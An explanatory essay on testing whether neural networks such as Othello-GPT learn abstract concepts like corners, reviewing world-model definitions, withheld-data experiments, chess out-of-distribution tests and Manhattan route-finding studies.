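# Whether neural networks learn abstract concepts such as corners, and how to test it

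## What it means for a network to have the concept of a corner

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes using examples. After training, a network can usually handle many inputs that were not among its examples, and researchers disagree about how it does so. One possibility is that it has learned an abstract concept, meaning a single internal variable or rule that it applies to many configurations (specific arrangements, such as positions in a board game) that share a property, including ones that were not in its training examples. The corner of a game board is a convenient test case. A child who understands what a corner is can point to all four without being taught each one separately. Good performance at a board game doesn't establish whether a network has a comparable concept, because the network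 could achieve that performance in at least three ways.

In the crudest case, the network stores something like a record of its training sequences and uses the most similar ones to predict the output for a new input. This is interpolation, which tends to work near the training data and fail far from it. Such a network should fail on any game whose moves don't resemble those of any game in its training data, whether or not the game involves a corner.

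A network could instead learn many local rules, each tied to particular squares, such as a rule that a move at the top left corner is legal when certain discs lie along one edge. Local rules can be combined freely, so the network might handle whole games unlike any in its training data. But it could not apply what it learned in one part of the board to another. If the training games never contained a certain pattern at the bottom right corner, the network should fail on that pattern there, even after a million examples of the mirror image at the top left. Only a network with one concept for all the corners should get the missing pattern right, because whatever it learned at one corner would apply to the other three.

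Real networks may well mix these. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree and ties it to compression. A system that merely memorises its data has compressed nothing and understands nothing, while one with a compact internal model that predicts well under many conditions understands a good deal. Most systems fall between the two. Freeborn thinks the competence of present networks tends to consist of fragments, each reliable in a limited range of cases, with little to unify them. If he is right, a network will often have the concept of a corner over only part of the board.

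### Othello and Othello-GPT

Much of the evidence comes from Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) list three rules for a legal move: the square must be empty, it must be the player's turn, and the new disc must flank opposing discs. A new disc flanks opposing discs when a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line from it passes through one or more of them, without a gap, and then reaches another of the player's own discs. This line of opposing discs ending in the player's own is a flanking pattern. The flanked discs turn over and change colour. A player who has no flanking move misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

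In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, in a language model) and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, in which each position can use information from earlier positions, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Othello-GPT has 8 layers and uses 512 numbers at each position. Cao and colleagues report that it has 25.3 million parameters.

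The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The tokens are arbitrary labels. Li and colleagues number them row by row, so A4 is the 4th, H6 is the 58th, and the four corners are tokens 1, 8, 53 and 60. The network receives no board, coordinates, colours or rules. Its parameters start out random, so token 1 is initially no more closely related to token 8 than to token 30. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses this arbitrariness in a variant called Iago, which scrambles the assignment of tokens to squares. A network trained from scratch should learn equally well under any assignment, and any geometry it learns must come from regularities in the games.

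Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves to train the network. At each step the network predicted the next move, and training raised the probability it gave to the move that actually followed. Because the moves were chosen at random, the best the network could do was spread its probability over all the legal moves and give none to the others. Training therefore pushed it to learn the rules, even though it received only lists of moves.

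Li and colleagues tested the network on games outside its training set, checking at every step whether the move it rated most probable was legal. Its error rate was 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A third version, trained on championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. That version is harder to compare with the first because the championship collection had only about 140,000 games in total, well under a hundredth of the number in the random set used to train the first network, and because expert players do not choose their moves at random.

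Later measurements slightly qualify the headline figure. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ran the released network on 1,000 new random games, and 58,958 of its 58,992 predictions (99.94%) were legal. The rate fell to 98.67% immediately after a missed turn. The move list does not mark missed turns, so the network has to infer from the moves alone that the same player is about to move again. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, including those that are not its top choice. That total grows during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

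Memorizing whole games cannot explain such results. The 20 million training games cover only a tiny fraction of possible Othello games, and Li and colleagues found that the network performed almost as well when they removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from training. Local rules and a shared concept both remain possible explanations, because either would produce legal moves in new games.

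### Flanking from a corner, and knowing that it is a corner

Three straight lines run from the corner square A1, one along each edge and one along the diagonal, and each passes through seven other squares. A move at A1 is legal if, on at least one of these lines, a row of opposing discs starts next to the corner and is followed by one of the player's own discs. The row can be one to six discs long, because the line must also have room for the player's own disc. This gives 3 × 6 = 18 flanking patterns for one corner and 72 for all four.

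The same method can be used to count the patterns on the whole board. A square with *d* squares beyond it in some direction has *d* − 1 flanking patterns in that direction, or none if *d* is zero. Adding these up along a row of eight gives 21 patterns in each direction, or 42 for the row. The eight rows and eight columns therefore have 672. A diagonal of *n* squares has (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) patterns, and all the diagonals together have 364, which brings the total to 1,036. Of these, 76 would permit a move on one of the four central squares, where nobody can ever move, so only 960 can affect play.

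A programmer would cover all 960 patterns with one rule: a move to an empty square is legal if, stepping outward from it in at least one of the eight directions, you cross one or more opposing discs and then land on a disc of your own. The rule is the same everywhere on the board and stays the same when the board is turned. A network with local rules would instead need a separate rule for each pattern, or for each small group of patterns that permit a move on the same square.

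A network could also learn something in between, using the board's symmetry but nothing more, with one set of rules for each class of equivalent squares. Two squares are equivalent if rotating the board by quarter-turns or reflecting it can move one to the other, because the legal moves rotate or reflect with the board. The 64 squares fall into only 10 such classes, one of which consists of the four corners. The 72 corner patterns likewise reduce to 12, six along an edge and six along a diagonal. Such a network would have a good concept of a corner. It would still lack the general flanking rule, because it would have to learn separately for each class that a row of two opposing discs works the same way as it does elsewhere.

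The converse case matters more for designing a test. The flanking rule does not refer to corners, so a network that had mastered it would play every corner correctly, but might have no internal variable that distinguishes corners from other squares. Legal play at the corners, even at a corner left out of the training games, is therefore evidence that the network has learned a flanking rule shared across squares, but not yet that it has a concept of a corner.

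Othello players value corners because a disc placed there counts for its owner until the end of the game. To flip a disc, the opponent must flank it with discs on both sides along some line. A corner lies at the end of every line that passes through it, so a disc there can never be flipped. This safety matters a great deal for winning, but it is of little use for listing legal moves, except that a network keeping track of colours would never need to revise a corner once a player had filled it. Othello-GPT's main training games contain no strategy, so the task rewards learning the flanking rule but gives the network almost no reason to represent the safety of corners.

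Some evidence suggests that what a network represents depends on what its training rewards. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal record of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of its predicted move dropped. In the network trained on random games, almost all the squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if expert moves depend on wider features of the position. Failing to find the concept "safe square" in the random-game network would therefore reveal little about whether networks can form abstract concepts. The test has to look for a property that the training task rewards. For the random-game network, that property is flanking, which the rules require at the corners as they do elsewhere. The strategic concept of a corner is better tested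 in networks trained on games between players who were trying to win.

### World models and abstract concepts

Researchers more often ask whether Othello-GPT has a world model, that is, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produces its data, which it uses for its task. The term has been a loose one. Three members of the original Othello-GPT team tried to tighten it: Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a formal definition, limited to the representation of states. They take their cue from probing, in which an experimenter trains a small classifier, a probe, to read some property from a network's activations. (Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with high accuracy.)

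The definition goes as follows. Let *W* be the world, here an actual game with its board and discs. An observation function α turns *W* into the network's input *X*, here the list of moves. The network computes an output *Y*, the scores of the 60 tokens, and one can cut that computation at some layer into two stages: *f*₁ leads from the input to the activations *Z*, and *f*₂ from the activations to the output. The activations contain a world model *M* if there is a function φ from the world to *M*, and a readout *g* from the activations to *M*, such that

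φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α.

In words, looking at the real board and writing down its state gives the same result as feeding the moves to the network and reading the state from its activations. Both φ and *g* must belong to a class of simple functions that the experimenter fixes beforehand. For instance, *g* might have to be linear. Without this limit, almost any network would meet the definition, because a complicated enough readout could work out the board by itself.

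Two further conditions exclude trivial cases, and they make the most obvious corner variables among the least informative to look for. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple readout could get it straight from the input, and as emergent only if no simple function recovers it from the output. The variable "the last move took a corner" fails the first condition because one can read it off the input by checking for four tokens, so finding it in the activations shows nothing. "A corner move is legal now" fails the second because the output already contains it in the scores for the same four tokens. Even the colour of a disc in a corner is suspect. No move can flip the disc, so it keeps the colour of whoever placed it, and that follows from whether the move number is odd or even unless somebody has missed a turn.

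On the same account, a world model is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way. The usual test is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations and checks whether the output changes to match. A world model may also be local, meaning that it holds only in some situations. The definition does not require accuracy. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but the three authors see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They add that a network that fits the definition only approximately may be using a world model together with assorted rules of thumb.

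These clauses don't settle the question about corners, because a network could satisfy all of them with 64 unrelated internal records, one for each square, and separate machinery to update each record. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, report that Othello-GPT's records do have parts in common. But a network could store squares in a common format without having a common rule for using them.

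The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sets a stricter standard in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). She wants a world model to be causal, abstract and easy to use. By abstract she means compressed, rather than a large set of statistical associations, and by easy to use she means that the system can get answers from it without too much work. She accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board is causal and relevant to its task, but not that anyone has shown it to be abstract or easy to use. She points to a report that the network computes the board from many rules that each apply to a small area. (Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, have since automated the search for units that encode rules of the game.) She thinks people probably also rely on a mixture of compressed models and associations, but that their limited memory and speed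 force them to compress more.

Her illustration is a ten-by-ten board. Someone who understands Othello can move to one at once, but a collection of rules for particular squares would not carry over. This illustrates abstraction very well, but it would be an unfair test of Othello-GPT. The larger board has 96 playable squares and the network has tokens for only 60, so it would fail however well it understood the game. The same ability can be tested on the eight-by-eight board. An experimenter could leave certain flanking patterns at one corner out of the training data, keep their mirror images at the other three, and check whether the network still treats the moves that the omitted patterns permit as legal.

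## Withholding situations from training

Researchers usually test a network by setting aside some examples at random, training it on the rest, and measuring how well it handles the ones they set aside. A good score on such a random split shows that the network has not merely memorized individual examples, but it shows little else, because the test cases are of the same kinds as the training cases and often closely resemble particular ones.

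Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, and most belong to a group of up to eight that rotations and reflections turn into one another. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026), a study of language models trained on the game, found that under a random split all 549 test positions had a rotated or reflected copy in the training set. The researchers added a second split that put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The models chose the best move about as often in the withheld groups as in the training groups, which is evidence that they were not just recalling stored positions. But they had not learned the symmetry. The researchers gave one model pairs of boards from the withheld groups that were rotations or reflections of each other and had a single best move each. It chose corresponding moves in only 62.7% of the pairs, while a player who used the symmetry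 would have done so in all of them.

A stricter test withholds a whole kind of situation, and what a success rules out then depends on what the experimenter removed. Removing every game that starts in a certain way tests for stored sequences. Removing one combination of familiar parts tests whether the network stores combinations whole. Only a removal confined to one part of the board, like the one proposed above for a corner, tests for local rules. (Chess has its own version of such tests: Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, gave a network situations very different from its training data.)

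To test whether a network can find good moves in unfamiliar positions, researchers should keep mirror images of those positions out of training. But if they want to test whether it has one concept for all four corners, they should leave the mirror images in, because the network would have to generalise from them.

### A quarter of the Othello game tree

Li and colleagues withheld a quarter of the game tree from Othello-GPT's training by removing every game that opens with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. A network trained on 20 million random games without that opening chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original network.

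Li and colleagues do not specify which games produced the 0.02% error rate. They write that the network had seen none of the test sequences before, which would be true whether they tested only games opening with C5 or the whole validation set, since no validation game was used in training. An online commentary, *Large language models learn to represent the world*, takes the figure to cover the full range of legal positions. In that case, only about a quarter of the test games opened with C5, so the overall figure could understate the error rate in those games. But even if every error fell in a C5 game, the rate there would be about 0.08%, or at most 0.1% allowing for rounding. On either reading, the network almost always chose legal moves after an opening it had not seen in training.

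However, the removal excluded less than it seems, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If Black opens at C5, White replies at C6 and Black plays D6, the board is identical to the one after D6, C6, C5, and White moves next in both cases. The second order is a valid start for a game in the reduced training set, so anything that can happen from that position can also happen in a retained game. Li and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and answer that the network sees only moves, never boards, and that they wanted to prevent it from memorising its input. This is a fair answer about stored sequences, but many of the positions that follow from the withheld opening stayed in the data.

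The removed games also have exact counterparts among the retained ones. GNOME's *Example game first moves*, a help page for a computer version of the game, states that the four first moves are equivalent by symmetry. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 turns every game that opens with C5 into a legal game that opens with E3. The reduced set therefore lacked one of four mirror-image copies of the game tree, but it lost no type of situation.

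The most serious difficulty is that the experiment rules out only stored sequences, not local rules. A network with a separate rule for each of the 960 usable flanking patterns would still have learned those rules from the remaining games, because players fill the corners long after the first move and a row of discs leading to A1 can arise from any opening. With 20 million games to learn from, such a network would lose little from the missing quarter and would pass the test with 72 unrelated rules for the corners.

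### A rule with one row missing

To rule out interpolation as well, an experimenter needs a case where the most similar examples all point to the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, a preprint from the company Kortical, built one from a cellular automaton. This is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a table of eight rows defines the rule. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this operation exclusive or (XOR).

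Suppose the training data never include the answer for 110. The last column gives the number of cells in which each other row differs from the row for 110.

| Left | Centre | Right | Next value | Cells that differ from 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (withheld) | – |
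| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest neighbours of 110 are 010, 100 and 111, which all have the answer 1, but the correct answer for 110 is 0. Whichever row is missing, its nearest neighbours all have the opposite answer, because changing one cell always switches the number of 1s between odd and even.

Giving weight to more distant rows does not help. Let *w*(*d*) be the weight that a method gives to a row differing in *d* cells. The wrong answer then receives 3*w*(1) + *w*(3) and the right one receives 3*w*(2). As long as closer rows count at least as much as distant ones, the right answer never receives more weight than the wrong one. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods of prediction by similarity, and for decision trees, which sort cases into groups and take a majority vote in each. A tree forms its groups by fixing the values of certain cells. In the full table, any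 such group of two or more rows is half 0s and half 1s, so deleting the withheld row from its group leaves the wrong answer in the majority. All these methods should score 0% on the missing row, which is more useful to an experimenter than 50% would be because it distinguishes interpolation from guessing.

A network with no information about the neighbourhood 110 could only guess its outcome, but Gray's training provides that information indirectly. The network, a two-layer transformer, starts from a random row of 101 cells and predicts four successive rows, using each prediction as the next input. The loss excludes its predictions at cells whose true neighbourhood is 110 and includes all others. A wrong prediction at an excluded cell isn't penalised at that step, but it becomes part of the next input, where it can cause errors that are penalised.

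A small example shows that this is enough to work out the missing answer. Suppose five adjacent cells are 0 1 1 0 0. The known rows of the table turn the second cell into 0 (from 011) and the fourth into 1 (from 100). The third cell has the neighbourhood 110, so its next value is the missing answer, *x*. One step later, the third cell's neighbourhood is 0*x*1, and the data show that the cell becomes 1. Since 001 gives 1 and 011 gives 0, *x* must be 0.

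Gray used an equation solver to confirm that the evidence is sufficient in general. One step left the hidden answers completely undetermined, but two steps determined all of them, with an average of about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns.

Training did not always find the answer, but it succeeded more often when it ran longer. Gray repeated each experiment with ten seeds (random starting points for training) and counted a run as a success if the network got at least 70% of the withheld cases right. Gray withheld each of the table's eight rows in turn, and after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), 8 of the 80 runs had succeeded. All 8 successes came from two rows, which Gray did not repeat with longer training. On the other six rows, training for 220 epochs raised the number of successes from 0 to 47 out of 60, so comparing the overall totals, 8 of 80 and 47 of 60, understates the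 effect of longer training.

The 13 failures are also concentrated in two rows, with seven on one and six on the other. The remaining four rows had no failures with any seed. Gray attributes the failures to networks settling on a different rule that was consistent with their training examples. This seems to conflict with the solver's result that two steps determine the hidden answers, and he doesn't reconcile the two.

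Gray also fitted a formula to the outputs of two networks that got every withheld case right, and reports that it matched with zero error. The formula has eight adjustable coefficients and there are eight possible inputs, so it would fit any rule exactly. The fit confirms that these networks produce the outputs of XOR, which is all he claims for it, but does not show how they compute them.

A wider rule gave steadier results. In Rule D each cell depends on five cells, itself and two on either side, so the table has 32 rows, of which Gray withheld eight. With what he calls soft unrolling, the network passes its predictions to the next step as probabilities, so training can trace a later error back to the prediction that caused it. All ten runs succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 96.7% on the withheld rows. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 first prevents this tracing, and accuracy fell to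 65.5%. Networks that predicted only one step ahead scored 63.1%, close to the 62.5% that Gray gives as the output bias, which is roughly what a network would score by always choosing the more common answer. The comparison supports his account of where the evidence comes from. But his proof that interpolation fails covers only pure XOR, so it does not apply to Rule D, even though Rule D gave the more dependable result.

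Gray presents these results as an existence proof that a standard transformer can find a rule even when similarity to known cases would give the wrong answer. One success would be enough, and he has dozens. As he acknowledges, the proof does not extend to what any large language model does. His networks have two layers and 64 numbers per position, the rules are exact, and the training examples contain no noise. The title also slightly overstates the experiment, since the networks saw the consequences of the missing row thousands of times, and training penalised them for getting those wrong.

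Gray's experiment excludes interpolation, but it doesn't show that anything learned at one position carries over to another, which also matters for the question about corners. Gray hid the missing pattern at every position along the row, and each position had its own indirect evidence, so a network with 101 separate rules, one per position, could in principle have passed.

### Withheld combinations

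Gray's second experiment removes a combination and keeps its parts. It uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63: five logical ones, such as AND and XOR, which act on the numbers' binary digits, and two that shift the digits left or right. The network receives five numbers, four of which satisfy

(*a* op₁ *b*) op₂ *c* = *d*.

The network must identify the two operations and write out a derivation that includes the intermediate result and a final answer. The seven operations form 7 × 7 = 49 ordered pairs. Gray withheld one pair at a time and trained on the other 48, with about 3,000 examples of each. The training data therefore included both operations of the withheld pair many times, but never in that combination.

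Across all 49 choices of missing pair, mean accuracy was 41.8%. The best interpolation baseline, kernel ridge regression, averaged 4.3%, and two others scored zero on every pair. The easiest pair averaged 73.2% and the hardest 9.2%. The hardest pairs tended to involve operations that give similar results, such as AND and OR. Replacing the familiar symbols with arbitrary letters made little difference, but leaving the intermediate values out of the training derivations lowered accuracy on XOR followed by OR from 73.2% to 29.1%.

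The network clearly did something that the baselines could not, but it was far from having learned seven operations that it could combine freely. A comparison method that Gray lists as "learned tables" scored at least 99% on each of the seven pairs for which he gives a figure, so the data contained enough information to solve the task almost perfectly. The network's mean of 41.8% fits Freeborn's account of fragmented competence better than it fits the learning of a general rule.

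### Outlines and Sudoku

Experiments of this type predate the debate about language models. In *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) tested whether GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, could learn the difference between horizontal and vertical. When they trained it on filled rectangles and tested it on filled ellipses, about 100 training images per class gave nearly perfect accuracy, and even 10 gave about 90%. The network had much more difficulty when they trained it on outlines of rectangles and tested it on filled rectangles, although the shape was the same, and more training images did not make the results more consistent.

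This order of difficulty is probably the opposite of what people would have predicted. Nothing in a set of outlines indicates that the filling is irrelevant. "Horizontal outline" fits the training data as well as "horizontal shape" does, so the network had no reason to prefer the second. More variety improved the scores, slightly when outlines of ellipses were added and further when the network was trained on outlines of irregular random shapes, even though the test still consisted of filled rectangles.

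Situations can be removed from training more cleanly in Sudoku, because its rules treat all rows, columns and digits alike. Nam, Abdool and colleagues (2022) used six-by-six grids in *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers*. They tested a technique called the hidden single, in which a digit must go in a certain cell because no other cell in the same row, column or box can hold it. The network had to confirm or reject a proposed digit by checking the other cells one by one. In separate experiments, the researchers left out of training the puzzles for two of the six rows, the puzzles that applied the technique along columns, or the puzzles about two of the six digits.

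Networks trained only on this technique scored close to chance, 50%, on the rows, columns or digits missing from its training examples. Nam and colleagues then added two simpler tasks, checking whether cells are filled and checking whether a cell can hold a digit, with examples from all rows, columns and digits. With these added, the networks did well on the missing rows and columns, but most still failed on the missing digits. One of the ten trained on all three tasks at once did well on the missing digits.

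The networks failed largely because they had learned to look for the digit at a fixed place in the prompt, and one of the simpler tasks put it at a different place than the main task did. When Nam and colleagues padded the shorter prompt so that the digits lined up, accuracy on the missing digits rose to 94.4%. Two other ways of encoding position raised accuracy about as much without padding. An experimenter who had stopped at the first result would have concluded that the network had no general concept of a digit, when much of the failure came from the layout of the text.

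### Designing a removal

A failure counts against a network only if the answer was recoverable from the remaining data. Gray could check this for Rule 150 with his solver, but most experimenters will have no such tool and must work it out by reasoning. When 14 of Rule D's 32 rows were hidden, all ten runs still succeeded, at 99.8% accuracy, but when 16 were hidden, none did. It is unclear from this result alone whether the remaining rows no longer determined the answer or training failed to find it. Removing data can also leave evidence for the wrong answer. In Othello, deleting only the games in which a player takes a corner in a certain way would teach the network that the move is illegal.

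Leaks work in the other direction and can be very hard to see in the results. Gray ran one version in which he hid the withheld answers only in the first predicted row, so the network could learn them directly from later rows. It scored 99.3%, barely above the 96.7% of the properly masked runs on Rule D, so nobody could have told from the score which experiment was sound. The remedy is to count how many of the withheld situations appear in the training data. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) trained networks on ten tic-tac-toe boards together with all their rotations and reflections. Of the 948 boards left for testing, 66 were among those copies.

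Counting also reveals unintended gaps. Cao and colleagues examined a public collection of 990,623 random Othello games and found that one of the four openings accounted for only 10.78% of them, although by symmetry it should account for 25%. The collection had been cut to a fixed file size, and most of the games removed began with that opening. Anyone training a network on the collection would unknowingly withhold many games with that opening.

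The experimenter has to run simple methods on the test to check that they fail. Gray gave a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, the same inputs and scored answers as his transformer. The forest was right in every case of the kinds it had trained on, but in less than 1% of the withheld ones. Where no proof is available, the experimenter can build the test set to defeat a shortcut. *The Geometry of Logic* counted the Xs, Os and blanks in the centre, corners and edges of each board, then kept only boards for which those counts would predict the wrong label. After removing overlaps with the training data and balancing the labels, this left 224 boards on which a network relying on the counts would do worse than chance. For the C5 removal, a suitable baseline would find the most similar training games and copy their next move. If that often produced legal moves, the 0.02% would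 be weaker evidence than it appears.

The average accuracy over seeds can be one that no single network has. Gray's longer runs on Rule 150 had a mean accuracy of 71.5%, but individual runs mostly either found the rule or missed it. Reporting each seed's result shows this split, and reporting results for each withheld row shows where the failures occur. New seeds give independent evidence only if the data vary too. Cao and colleagues found that, when the Othello collection was loaded in the usual way, changing the seed replaced about 80% of the games drawn, but the new games came from the same first one or two percent of the file.

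Ten years earlier, Stabinger and colleagues had also found that results varied widely between runs. In their hardest test, they trained GoogLeNet on outlines and then tested it on shapes filled with a texture running at right angles to the shape. With larger training sets, GoogLeNet classified every image correctly in some runs and did no better than guessing in others, and a lower error during training did not predict which runs would succeed.

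## Testing on situations unlike the training data

An experimenter can test a trained network on something its training data could not have contained, such as an impossible position, a different starting layout or a changed rule. Unlike withholding a situation from the training data, this doesn't require training a new network, which takes a lot of compute if the network is large. Examples of such tests include larger levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, which their designers meant to be new to every model.

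A network can be tested on an unfamiliar situation only if its input format can represent that situation. Othello-GPT takes only lists of moves as input, so an experimenter can't directly give it an unusual board. Many chess networks take a description of the board, which can contain any arrangement of pieces.

### Chess boards that training did not contain

Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters on chess positions from the website Lichess. The positions came from a collection of some 528 million, each labelled with the move that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rated best. The network reads a line of text giving the position of every piece, whose turn it is and a few other details. It then picks one of 1,968 moves, and nothing stops it from picking an illegal one.

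Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million boards of two kinds. On some, a player had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three white queens. On others, a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds arise only through promotion, when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

They tested the network on boards of these kinds, on shuffled starting positions, and on boards built to be as strange as possible. The shuffled positions include those of Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns under certain restrictions. Other researchers have used Chess960 to test whether they can read chess concepts from a network's activations. The strangest boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. In a real game, a player can have at most ten knights, the two they start with and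 eight from promoting every pawn.

| Boards | Legal move | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
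| Any shuffled starting position | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network almost always followed the rules, even on boards with far too many knights. No training board looked anything like these, so a network that copied the answer from the most similar training board should have done much worse.

However, as with the removal of the C5 opening in Othello, local rules could produce the same results. Each of the 1,968 moves includes a starting square and a destination, so a network could learn a separate rule for each pair of squares, such as that a knight on c3 may move to d5 unless a piece of its own side is there. Such rules would work as well for fifteen knights as for two. To rule them out, an experimenter would have to keep knights off part of the board during training.

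The network made only four illegal moves on the 1,000 puzzles of the kinds removed from the training data. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king from attack. Pins are harder than ordinary moves because they depend on several pieces along a line, as flanking does in Othello. But 342 of the positions contained a pinned piece, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

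### Following rules and adapting strategy

Whether a move is legal can be determined exactly on any board, but good strategy is harder to score. Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of strategy when a position has several good moves. At the start of a game, for example, many moves are about equally good, and two strong players will often choose differently. The puzzles have only one good move at each step, so a strong player and Stockfish should agree.

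Counting any of Stockfish's top ten moves as correct creates the opposite problem. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, so choosing at random would be correct at least half the time. Mészáros and colleagues note that only about 12 of the 20 are serious candidates, since strong players rarely open by moving a pawn one square. Choosing at random among those 12 could score up to 83%, not far below the network's 88.8%.

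The low scores are hard to interpret as well. On a board with nine knights and three rooks, White has very roughly 60 to 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's top move about as often as the network did. But White is winning easily on most such boards, so it matters little which winning move Stockfish ranks first. The same may be true of boards with three queens. Measuring how much each move worsens the player's position would be more informative.

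Complete games avoid this problem. In a tournament against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and finished third of six. In Chess960 it scored 36% and finished fifth, although 99.36% of its moves were legal. It seems to have done worse because it kept its usual openings when the arrangement of the pieces no longer favoured them. On 695 of the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions, it opened by moving a pawn to d4 or c4, while Stockfish chose those moves on only 267.

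In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate. The network made legal moves 95.96% of the time but finished last, with 15% of the points, against opponents adapted to the variant. Mészáros and colleagues report 31 wins as White and 76 as Black, but their table of results gives 45 wins as Black, and 76 is the total for both colours. Even 45 wins out of 250 is notable for a network that had never seen the variant, although a habit of capturing pieces would help Black whether or not the network had grasped the new goal.

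On Lichess the gap seemed to disappear, with ratings of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960. This is plausible, but the opponents differed in other ways. They were human in 57% of the Chess960 games and only 14% of the standard ones, and the Chess960 opponents had much higher ratings.

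Rules probably carry over to unfamiliar positions better than strategy does, because a move's legality depends on a few squares, while its quality depends on the whole position. For example, an Othello network could correctly identify which discs a corner move flanks on an unfamiliar board but badly misjudge whether the corner is worth taking.

### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, came to a much less favourable conclusion about networks that give directions. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions. The training data included no map. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million nearly shortest routes, and a third on 91 million random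 walks.

All three networks did well on new pairs of starting points and destinations. Between 96% and 99% of their routes followed real streets to the destination, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

The researchers then forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn with a fixed probability, and the network had to find its way from the new position. When this probability was 1%, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%, or to 66% if the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. At 10%, the rates were 8% and 6%. The map stayed the same throughout, although people sometimes describe the experiment as closing 1% of the streets.

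Each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so about 32% of them would have at least one detour. About 30% of routes failed, so a single detour seems to have made nearly every affected route fail. This network was trained on routes without wrong turns, so its training data had no examples of recovering from one.

The random-walk network handled detours much better. It still succeeded 99% of the time with a 1% chance of a detour, and 74% of the time when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Yet the study's best-known picture, a tangled map of Manhattan, came from this network. Vafa and colleagues collected its directions for 6,400 pairs of places and tried to draw a street map that fitted them. They kept the real intersections and added false streets only when a route could not otherwise be followed. The resulting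 map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. For comparison, they drew a second map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) instead concluded that the random-walk network had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. The figure was only 12.7% for a network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% for one trained on nearly shortest routes.

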